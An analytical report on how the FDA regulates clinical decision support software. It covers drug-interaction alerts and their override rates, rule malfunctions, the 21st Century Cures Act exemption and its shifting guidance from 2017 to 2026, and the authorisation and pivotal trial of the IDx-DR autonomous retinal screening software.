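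One committee member, Cook, called in *Dissenting Statement* for the government to regulate all health information technology, including every electronic health record, as Class III devices, the highest-risk class. Most of the committee preferred lighter measures, such as requiring vendors to register their products with ONC.

In 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to work with ONC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees wireless equipment, on a proposed strategy for regulating health IT. The three agencies' *FDASIA Health IT Report* (2014) settled how the FDA would treat most rule-based tools. It recommended no new areas of FDA oversight and divided decision support as follows.

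| The FDA would not focus on | The FDA would continue to oversee |
|---|---|
| Drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts | Software that detects or diagnoses disease on images |
| Most drug dosing calculations | Radiation treatment planning |
| Reminders for vaccination and cancer screening | Remote alarms from bedside monitors |
| Severity scores such as APACHE, used in intensive care | Planning and control of robotic surgery |
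| Suggested diagnoses drawn from a patient's record | Software that analyses heart tracings |

The agencies wrote that the FDA would leave the first group alone "even if they meet the statutory definition of a medical device". That group now included most dosing calculations, little more than three years after Shuren had named dose calculators among the products the FDA regulated.

The agencies sorted the products in the table by function and risk, not by whether the software uses written rules or learns from data. APACHE, which estimates how ill a patient is, came from statistical analysis of patient records, while programs that read heart tracings have long relied on handwritten criteria. The agencies judged that the first group's risks were generally low compared with its benefits, and argued that safety depends on how a hospital installs, adapts and uses the software as well as on the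 product itself.

The agencies proposed voluntary standards, testing, a public list of products and a national centre for health IT safety instead of regulation. They also wanted developers to disclose the rules and information sources behind their decision support. But they acknowledged that health workers persistently under-reported safety problems, and that vendor contracts and fear of liability kept some from sharing what they knew. The evidence that the risks were low was therefore weaker than it would have been with mandatory reporting.

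In December 2016 Congress turned much of this restraint into law by excluding decision support software from the device definition if it meets four tests. The FDA's 2026 guidance lists interaction alerts among its examples of non-device software, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the warning. It recommends linking the alert directly to a trusted, up-to-date source, such as the government's database of drug labels. Australia's regulator also expressly excludes many alerts and risk calculators, according to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a law article on decision support that harms patients. In the European Union, software that checks a patient's prescriptions for interactions can be a medical device, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

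### What the trials found

Researchers have tested decision support in many controlled trials, although no agency required it. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 studies, 94 of them randomised, with about 1.2 million patients. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), so about one patient in 17 received a vaccination, test or drug that they would otherwise have missed. Results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more. Gains were larger where few patients had been receiving the recommended care beforehand.

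The effect on health was much smaller. Thirty trials reported clinical results such as controlled blood pressure, and the median gain in patients reaching the target was 0.3 percentage points. Some drop is to be expected, because an extra blood test or prescription improves health only if it leads to treatment that works and that the patient keeps up.

Moja, Kwag and colleagues (2014) examined deaths and illness in *Effectiveness of Computerized Decision Support Systems Linked to Electronic Health Records*. In 16 trials with 37,395 patients, the risk of death with decision support was 0.96 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.08), which is consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. In nine trials, the risk of illness with decision support was 0.82 times the risk without it (0.68 to 0.99), though the researchers could not rule out that selective reporting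 had exaggerated this benefit.

These trials are better evidence about patients than is publicly available for most authorised AI devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only three authorised devices to a trial whose main measure matters directly to patients. As a category, the software that the FDA left alone is therefore better tested than the AI devices it authorised. But the trials cover many kinds of prompts and reminders, so they provide little evidence about interaction alerts in particular. A hospital's alerts may also work much worse than those in a trial, where researchers chose the rules carefully and watched what happened.

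### Why doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug safety alerts. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% in earlier studies. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs.

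Override rates can be high even when doctors are careful. A doctor who has already lowered the warfarin dose and ordered a clotting test is right to dismiss the warning. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, including 98% of those for duplicate drugs and 96.5% of those for allergies. Most of these alerts interrupted doctors unnecessarily.

Doctors also dismissed alerts that mattered. When the software suggested a different drug or dose because of a patient's poor kidney function, only 2.2% of the overrides were appropriate, compared with 26.4% for suggestions based on age. This may be because doctors who see dozens of needless alerts learn to close them without reading them, a habit known as alert fatigue. The study didn't test that explanation, and some doctors may have underestimated the risk to the kidneys.

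Hospitals can reduce the number of warnings by switching off the less serious ones, but then they have to decide which risks doctors may never be warned about. Publishers of commercial knowledge bases have an incentive to include more interactions, because they may be sued if they omit one and a patient dies, but are unlikely to be sued over an unnecessary warning. This may partly explain why their knowledge bases contain millions of drug pairs.

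### Missing warnings and broken rules

Override rates cover only the warnings that appear. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, tests for missing warnings using simulated patients. Hospital staff enter orders modelled on real cases in which a drug injured or killed someone, and record whether their software warns them.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Hospitals did best on basic checks, such as those for allergies and interactions, with the average rising from 69.8% to 85.6%. On more advanced checks, which also need information such as laboratory results or the patient's diagnosis, it rose from 29.6% to 46.1%.

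After nearly a decade of improvement, the average hospital's software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in the test. Hospitals take the Leapfrog test voluntarily, so those that don't could well do worse. The test also cannot measure how many patients were harmed, because a pharmacist or nurse may catch an order that the software let through.

Some warnings are missing because a rule that used to work has stopped working. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. Someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, but the rule still looked for the old code. It stopped recognising patients who started the drug, and nobody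 noticed for years.

A second rule, which prompted doctors to test young children for lead, stopped working after someone edited it by accident. The other two malfunctions produced false alerts. A software upgrade set off many of them, and an error in an outside drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one. People complain about false alerts because they are annoying, but they have no reason to report an alert that never appears.

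The four cases come from one hospital with an unusually strong research group in this field. But Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had at least one a year. These percentages are rough because the survey was small and officers who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

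### Is a readable rule a safer one?

The usual argument for regulating rule-based software more lightly than neural networks is that a clinician can read a rule and reject bad advice. A clinician can check the warfarin warning this way, but not the X-ray network's score.

The argument assumes, however, that the software shows a warning and that the doctor reads it. Override rates cast doubt on the second assumption. The amiodarone reminder shows that the first can fail, and a doctor cannot check advice that never appears. The FDA's 2026 guidance describes two errors that come from automation bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor who has come to depend on reminders may fail to act when a rule breaks, however clear the rule is.

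Reading the amiodarone rule would not have revealed the fault either, because its medical content was still correct and only the code linking it to the drug was out of date. Hospital staff could have found the fault by tracking how often each rule fired, since this rule's count would have fallen while the number of patients on the drug did not. The same kind of monitoring works for a neural network. Readable rules help more once someone suspects a problem, because a programmer can trace a broken rule to a single code and correct it the same day, while a faulty network may need new data and retraining.

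Premarket review by the FDA would probably not have prevented these failures, because the rules worked when the hospital introduced them. On this point the agencies' 2014 argument about local installation and use was sound. But device regulation involves more than premarket review. As Shuren told the Institute of Medicine's committee, device manufacturers must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can require them to have a quality system that covers installation and maintenance. The agency gave up these tools along with premarket review, although they suit the way alerts fail.

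Even full enforcement would probably not have covered the Brigham's amiodarone rule, because the hospital's own staff maintained it and the FDA was unlikely to treat a hospital as the manufacturer of its own reminders. Mandatory reporting would have been more useful for commercial knowledge bases and record systems, whose faults can reach many hospitals at once. It would also have given the agencies the figures on failures and injuries that they lacked when they judged the risk to be low.

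## The 2016 exemption for decision support software

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* lists them: hospital administration, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of test results, and decision support. Decision support software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption, and the FDA has published five versions of its interpretation since 2017.

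### The four tests

A decision support function is exempt only if it passes every test in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The short names in the table are informal.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Signal | The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors |
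| Information | The software displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies |
| Recommendation | The software supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease |
| Review | The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient |

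A company judges for itself whether its software meets the tests for exemption. If it is unsure, it can ask the FDA, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the transcript of the agency's March 2026 town hall for industry. None of the tests requires a study showing that patients benefit.

The tests apply to each function of a product separately, so a hospital's record system can contain both an exempt drug interaction alert and a regulated alarm. The FDA cannot regulate the alert as a device, but when it reviews the alarm, it may consider the alert's effect on the alarm.

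Congress also let the health secretary withdraw the exemption from a particular function. To do so, the secretary must find that using the function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. The secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, who would use the software and where, and whether a professional would have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its advice.

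Much depends on how the FDA interprets the tests, because Congress left important terms undefined. One is "signal acquisition system", which appears nowhere else in the act, according to *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump. The FDA's guidance is not binding on the agency or companies, but companies can use it to judge which products the agency is likely to pursue.

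In the January 2026 version, the FDA defines a pattern as a series of repeated measurements. Examples are the trace from a heart monitor, a genetic sequence and the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, and vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits usually are too. In the FDA's view, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated blood tests over 24 hours analyses a pattern, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids does not. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling, but it does not specify how many readings make a pattern.

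A radiologist's written report counts as medical information even though it describes an image, so software can use the finding "suspicious lesion" without failing the signal test, as long as a radiologist or a program already legally on the market has read the scan. To pass the information test, each input's relevance to the patient's care must be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

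The FDA reads the recommendation test narrowly. Software that advises patients fails the test because the user must be a health professional. Software that gives the professional one specific diagnosis, treatment or instruction also fails, because it must leave them a choice, for instance by ranking several treatments. Since January 2026, however, the agency has not enforced device rules on single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate.

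For the review test, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. A company can satisfy the test in other ways. But software for urgent decisions fails no matter how much its maker discloses, because the agency considers that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for this review.

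### How the FDA applies the tests

The table lists nine of the several dozen examples in the January 2026 guidance. The reasons in the table come from the guidance and from the slides for the March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), which match many of the examples to the tests they fail.

| What the software does | Tests it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|
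| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact, citing an up-to-date source | None | Not a device |
| Flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | None | Not a device |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Recommendation | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Recommendation, review | Device |
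| Makes the same prediction with added genetic data of no established relevance | Signal, information, recommendation | Device |
| Estimates from a CT scan whether a narrowed artery starves the heart of oxygen | Signal, information, recommendation | Device |
| Suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases whose key variables the maker does not disclose | Review | Device |
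| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre, based on the radiologist's findings and other facts | Recommendation, review | Device |
| Assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk | Recommendation, review | Device |

The two exempt functions still have to pass the review test, so a maker who hid the source of its drug warnings would lose the exemption.

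The cardiovascular software estimates a patient's risk from a few ordinary facts. It gives a single score instead of a list of options, so it fails the recommendation test and is legally still a device. The FDA does not enforce its device requirements for this software because one score is a clinically appropriate output for such a tool. The method of calculation does not affect this treatment. One company could add points for smoking and high blood pressure, and another could train a neural network on the same inputs. Both products would have the same status if they explained the basis for the score well enough for a doctor to review it.

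The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe to users, alongside expert panels, statistical modelling and meta-analyses of clinical studies. The mention is so brief that two legal commentaries, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) and one by Covington, say the guidance does not address AI. At the town hall, the FDA confirmed that software built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can pass the review test if a professional can check the basis for its advice.

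Shortening the forecast to 24 hours makes the same score a regulated device. At the town hall, the FDA explained that the doctor would have to act before having time to consider the basis for the score. The agency added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail, and that use in an intensive care unit does not by itself make a product a device. By contrast, it does not enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance leaves the cut-off unclear. A company whose score covers the next week or month can't tell from these examples whether the FDA would enforce device rules against it.

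Software that a doctor could replace with pencil and paper can also be a device if the decision is urgent. The guidance does not give the formula for the stroke transfer tool, but such tools often just add up points. The digoxin tool uses a patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood level of the drug. It would still be a device if a programmer wrote it as two or three if-then rules and displayed them on the screen, because it directs the doctor to give treatment that can't wait. The potassium warning is also a rule about digoxin, but it only shows doctors an abnormal result when they prescribe the drug. Alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are devices for the same reasons as the digoxin tool.

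The mammogram tool passes the other three tests. It reads the radiologist's report and not the image, it offers a list of options, and nobody has to act on the list at once. It fails the fourth because the doctor can't find out which parts of the record it uses, whether the developers tested it on patients it wasn't trained on, or which variables led to its suggestions. Training on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites does not make up for this. The FDA is concerned that the doctor cannot tell whether the results apply to the patient.

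Two other examples differ almost only in what they show the doctor. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and another ranks treatments for depression, each by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The chemotherapy program gives the doctor the full study reports, points out the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels, so it is exempt. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device. Its maker could probably make it exempt without changing how it ranks the treatments.

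The exemption therefore depends on the software's inputs, the urgency of the decision and whether the doctor can check the basis for the advice. The technique is not one of the criteria, but it affects whether the doctor can make that check. The developer of a rule can print it, while the developer of a neural network can disclose its inputs, training data and test results but may not be able to state which variables produced a particular recommendation. That information is one of the things missing from the mammogram tool. Developers can add software that estimates each variable's influence, but experiments with doctors raise doubts about how much such explanations help.

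Software also passes the review test if doctors can check the basis for its recommendations, whether or not they do. A drug interaction alert passes if it links to the evidence, even in a hospital where doctors dismiss most alerts without following the link.

### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

The FDA's first interpretation came much closer to exempting rule-based software and regulating neural networks. Under the draft guidance *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), for software to be exempt, the user had to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on it, and the sources behind the recommendation had to be publicly available. A doctor can work through a published guideline unaided but can't reproduce the output of a network with millions of weights. The draft gave "rule-based tools" that apply practice guidelines as an example of exempt software.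 Its examples of devices included a program that used an undisclosed algorithm to choose a class of blood pressure drug.

The draft exempted some kinds of rule-based software that the FDA later did not, although the statute had not changed. It exempted software that compared laboratory results with the accepted definition of diabetes and suggested whether the patient met it, and software that suggested raising a ventilator's oxygen setting by a fixed amount when the oxygen in a patient's blood fell within a certain range. Under the FDA's 2022 standards, the diabetes program would probably have failed because it gave one specific diagnosis, and the ventilator program because it gave a specific instruction in what could be an emergency.

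Companies criticised the 2017 draft as too strict, and in September 2019 the FDA issued a new one. Another law firm's analysis, Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), explains that the agency no longer required the software to rely on public sources or a doctor to be able to reach the same result alone. Machine learning could now qualify for the exemption if the maker explained the algorithm's logic and inputs to the professional.

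The 2019 draft also introduced a risk-based policy, described in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* (Lenz, 2019). The FDA borrowed a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. One axis was the patient's condition, classed as critical, serious or non-serious. The other was whether the software's information was used to treat or diagnose, to drive the patient's management or only to inform it. Only software that informed management counted as decision support. If a professional could review the basis for its recommendations, it was not a device, whatever the condition. If not, the FDA would regulate it for critical and serious conditions but exercise enforcement discretion for non-serious ones.

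Under this policy, some neural networks with unexplained logic could have been sold without review. Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Very Fine Line* describes one of the FDA's examples, a machine-learning algorithm with undisclosed logic that classified data such as blood test results and weight to alert professionals to possible problems. The agency considered it low-risk.

Industry liked the new draft better than the old one. According to MedTech Dive, the trade association AdvaMed found it consistent with what Congress intended, while the American Medical Association feared that it would leave too many kinds of software unregulated and put patients at risk. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, wanted the FDA to exclude still more software as low-risk.

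### The 2022 guidance and its critics

In its final guidance of September 2022, the FDA abandoned the risk grid and the enforcement discretion that went with it, and interpreted the exemption much more narrowly. Akin Gump's analysis describes the main changes. Software failed the recommendation test if it calculated a risk score for a particular disease, told the doctor that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one, or supported time-critical decisions. The information test now covered only what professionals would normally discuss with each other or with a patient, and how often something was measured helped determine what counted as a signal. The FDA also dropped the proposals to spare some software intended for patients.

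A cardiovascular risk score was therefore a device subject to FDA enforcement, unless another policy covered it, such as the agency's existing policy on calculations that doctors routinely use. A company that had relied on the 2019 draft might have had to stop selling its product or apply for authorisation, even if the product's basis was fully open to review.

The FDA justified much of this by citing automation bias. It argued that users were more likely to accept software's output without considering other information when it gave one answer instead of a list of options, and that people in a hurry had less time to question the output.

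Lawyers for the industry criticized the guidance within days. *Legal expert* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reports that Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, called it a "disaster" for the decision support industry. Thompson argued that the statute exempts software that makes a recommendation, without requiring the recommendation to be vague or one of several. He also objected to the limit on the information exempt software may use, because machine learning developers hoping to exceed human accuracy often add data that doctors do not ordinarily use. Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel of the FDA, said that nothing in the Cures Act distinguishes urgent decisions from others. Senger welcomed the clarification that separate test results are not signals, since a broad reading of "signal" could have brought much decision support under regulation.

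In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it exceeded the agency's legal authority (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The coalition said that software should be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency should not automatically make it a device (Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted*). Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition, arguing that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech (BioWorld, *FDA’s guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned that the policy could keep advanced AI tools out of patients' electronic records, where he saw one of their most valuable uses, according to RAPS, a professional society for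 regulatory staff.

Members of Congress also objected. Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior minority member of the Senate health committee and later its chairman, accused the FDA of ignoring Congress's instructions in a letter published by the committee (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He argued that the agency had expanded its authority without showing that the software was likely to cause serious harm, which is the standard for withdrawing the exemption. He pointed out that many decision support tools come from small medical practices that had never dealt with the FDA. He also complained that the agency had made a major change through guidance instead of a formal regulation, which would have required it to invite public comment. Fox reports in *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance* that seven members of Congress later asked the head of the FDA's device centre to clarify the guidance.

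The critics had a stronger case on single recommendations than on urgency. The statute refers to "recommendations", and Covington suggests that the FDA relied heavily on the plural. But the plural is weak evidence that Congress meant to regulate a program that names the one correct antibiotic and exempt one that names three. The text better supports the FDA on urgency, because a doctor can't review the basis for advice that requires action within seconds. However, Congress mentioned a "reasonable opportunity" for review only in the section on withdrawing the exemption. That suggests it cared about the time available, but perhaps also that it expected the government to deal with doubtful software case by case, after publishing its evidence.

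The FDA can answer that the withdrawal procedure is for software that passes the four tests, and that the disputed software never did. A court might have had to settle the matter, but guidance has no legal force, so companies could not challenge it in court until the agency acted on it, as Al-Faruque explained in 2022.

### The revisions of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency kept most of its interpretation of the exemption but relaxed its enforcement.

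The biggest change concerned software that gives a single recommendation. It still fails the recommendation test, but the FDA no longer enforces device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. The agency also deleted its sentence ruling out risk scores and gave several scores as examples of the new policy. Besides the cardiovascular score, the examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to conservative treatment or a surgeon. The same kind of software is a regulated device if the back pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment.

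Under this change, software that gives a single recommendation is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes the change, not quite accurately, as allowing such software to count as non-device software. The result is the same for a company as long as the policy lasts. But the FDA can end the policy by issuing new guidance, as it did when it dropped the risk-based policy of 2019, whereas it would need an order from the health secretary or a new law to regulate software that passes all four tests.

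The policy also requires that only one option be clinically appropriate, but Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide this. For some infections one antibiotic is clearly best, but for many others doctors disagree, and a program that picked one antibiotic for those might not qualify.

The FDA also made smaller changes. Information can now pass the information test even if doctors do not commonly discuss it, provided that accepted sources support its relevance. The FDA also specified that ordinary vital signs taken at separate times are generally not a pattern. For the review test, it kept its list of recommended disclosures but asked for a level of detail suited to the user and warned against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger think this will help companies with complex or proprietary algorithms by letting them describe the algorithms in more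 general terms. It could also leave a doctor with too little information to judge whether the software suits a particular patient.

The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the recommendation test to the review test, where the statute supports it best. This made little difference to which products are devices, because urgent software had already failed both tests under the 2022 guidance. The agency initially left in some of the old wording. On 29 January it reissued the guidance with what it called a minor correction, deleting references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the recommendation test. Several examples at the end still give urgency as a reason for failing both tests.

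The FDA was criticised for making substantial changes in its 2026 revisions without first asking for public comment, as it had been for its 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger call the lack of consultation unusual. They generally favour lighter regulation of low-risk software and advise companies that would benefit from it, but they question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score or a likely diagnosis can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it.

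This concern is reasonable. A risk score has to pass the review test to benefit from the enforcement policy, and the FDA recommends that its maker describe the results of validation studies for that purpose. A doctor can use the description to judge whether the studies were good enough, but a busy doctor may not read it, and no FDA reviewer reads it before the product goes on sale. The policy therefore relies on doctors to do some of the work that FDA reviewers do for an authorised device, although doctors usually see only the maker's summary and not the underlying data.

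### The evidence on automation bias

Automation bias was central to the FDA's reasoning in 2022 and still plays a smaller part. Cassidy's letter asked the agency what evidence it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. The 2026 guidance, which appeared almost two years later, cites one source on automation bias, M. L. Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, a six-page paper from a 2004 conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley criticises the FDA for relying on the paper because it predates widespread smartphone use, and adds that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work.

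The paper's aerospace setting is a stronger objection than its age, since people have not obviously become more sceptical of computers since 2004. A paper on time-critical systems may support the general claim that people under time pressure rely too much on automated advice. It can't show how often doctors accept a wrong risk score, or whether a list of options protects patients better than a single answer. Doctors might just choose the first item on a ranked list. The FDA has now dropped its claim that single answers make the bias more likely, but kept the claim about urgency.

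Senger objected more broadly in 2022 that all decision support is automated, so if automation bias is a problem, it is a problem for all of it. Some products are still riskier than others, and the FDA could reasonably be stricter where doctors have less time to think. But stricter rules for urgent software don't help a doctor who fails to act because an exempt reminder, like the one for amiodarone, has stopped working.

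## Eye screening authorised on a prospective trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and tells a primary care clinic whether a person with diabetes should see an eye doctor. No specialist reads the photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. The 2016 exemption could not have covered it, because it analyses an image and the clinic relies on its result without reviewing the basis for it.

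Diabetic retinopathy develops when high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. People often notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that more than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight to the disease each year, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. A photograph taken during an ordinary diabetes appointment could spare many patients a second visit, but few primary care doctors are comfortable judging a retina.

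### From photograph to referral

Clinic staff photograph each eye twice with one particular camera, the Topcon NW400. One image centres on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images to the company's servers.

An image-quality algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail either check, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and retakes them. In the trial, after three failed attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

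A diagnostic algorithm then searches the images for the signs that eye doctors look for: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Separate detectors find the different kinds of lesion. Most are deep neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images, but the microaneurysm detector uses an older technique based on a bank of image features. Another machine-learning algorithm, trained separately, combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

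The clinic receives either a result of more than mild retinopathy, with advice to refer the patient, or a negative result, with advice to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). The academy's guidelines recommend closer follow-up or treatment instead of a yearly check once retinopathy is more than mild. If the photographs are still unusable, the clinic should retest or refer the patient, according to the labelling.

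### How far anyone can check the result

Because the software looks for known lesions, its developers can test each detector separately and sometimes explain the software's mistakes. This would be harder with a network trained to go straight from a whole image to a diagnosis. In the trial, for example, the software gave more false alarms in people under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that it misclassifies a shiny membrane, common in younger retinas, as exudates. They also argue that haemorrhages and exudates are signs of the disease in people of every race, so looking for them should reduce the risk of racial bias.

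The clinic benefits little from the software's lesion detection. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, the software reports image quality and whether the disease is present. The summary mentions no list or map of lesions. The company does not release the source code, and the step that weighs the lesions against each other is learned from data. A family doctor with a positive result can't tell whether it came from a haemorrhage or a reflection. An eye doctor could check the photographs, but then the screening would no longer be autonomous. The case for trusting the software therefore rests on how often it is right.

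### The 2017 trial

From January to July 2017 IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the study excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurring or floaters. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the study, and Abràmoff has a financial interest in the company, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

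For the reference standard, certified photographers used a different camera to take wide-field stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the macula in cross-section to look for swelling. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who did not know the software's results, graded the photographs on an established severity scale and settled disagreements by majority vote.

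To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The company had also discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA. The table gives the observed results for participants with both a reading-centre grade and a software result, except in the last row, which covers everyone with a grade.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) |
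| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Positive results that were correct | 173 of 238 (72.7%) |
| Negative results that were correct | 556 of 581 (95.7%) |
| Photographs the software could read | 819 of 852 (96.1%) |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends below its 85% target, so the trial firmly ruled out only a sensitivity as low as 75%. The software missed 25 people with more than mild disease. It flagged all 16 who had the most advanced form, in which abnormal new vessels grow, but missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula.

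Midway through the trial, the organisers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 analysed participants recruited without this targeting, 97 (19.4%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24.2% overall. At that lower rate, about 69% of positive results would be correct, and in a clinic where one patient in ten had the disease, about half would be. A false positive sends the patient to an eye doctor, a visit that guidelines recommend every year anyway.

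The software gave no result for 33 people, ten of whom had more than mild disease. (One passage of the FDA's summary gives 38 instead of 33.) A clinic that followed the labelling would refer all 33. If it sent them home instead, the share of people with more than mild disease who were caught would fall to about 83%. Almost a quarter of participants needed eye drops before the software could give a result.

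Another 40 people lacked a complete grade from the reading centre. Black participants made up 47% of everyone whose results the researchers could not analyse and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the racial difference between these groups as not significant, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The trial therefore provides less information about Black patients than their enrolment suggests. The gap doesn't show that the software was less accurate for them, and the trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy.

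An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and the inclusion of patients as they arrived. Many makers of cleared devices test only stored images, which would not have revealed the drop. In three earlier studies that used the same severity scale, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but 87% compares well with their results.

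### What the FDA required of this kind of device

The company's De Novo request is dated 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April, after giving the product "breakthrough" status and an accelerated review. The decision put retinal diagnostic software in Class II with six special controls, which the eCFR lists under this device type.

| Special control | What IDx supplied |
|---|---|
| Documentation of the algorithms, camera requirements, cybersecurity and handling of failures | A hazard analysis, tests of the software and a minimum image size |
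| Clinical data on accuracy under expected conditions of use, including variation between users and cameras | The 900-person trial, and a smaller study that photographed 24 people ten times each |
| A training programme for taking and processing images | The four-hour course |
| A test of how the training affects users' performance | Evidence that newly trained staff obtained usable images from 96% of participants |
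| A protocol defining which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness | Criteria for when a change needs a new 510(k) |
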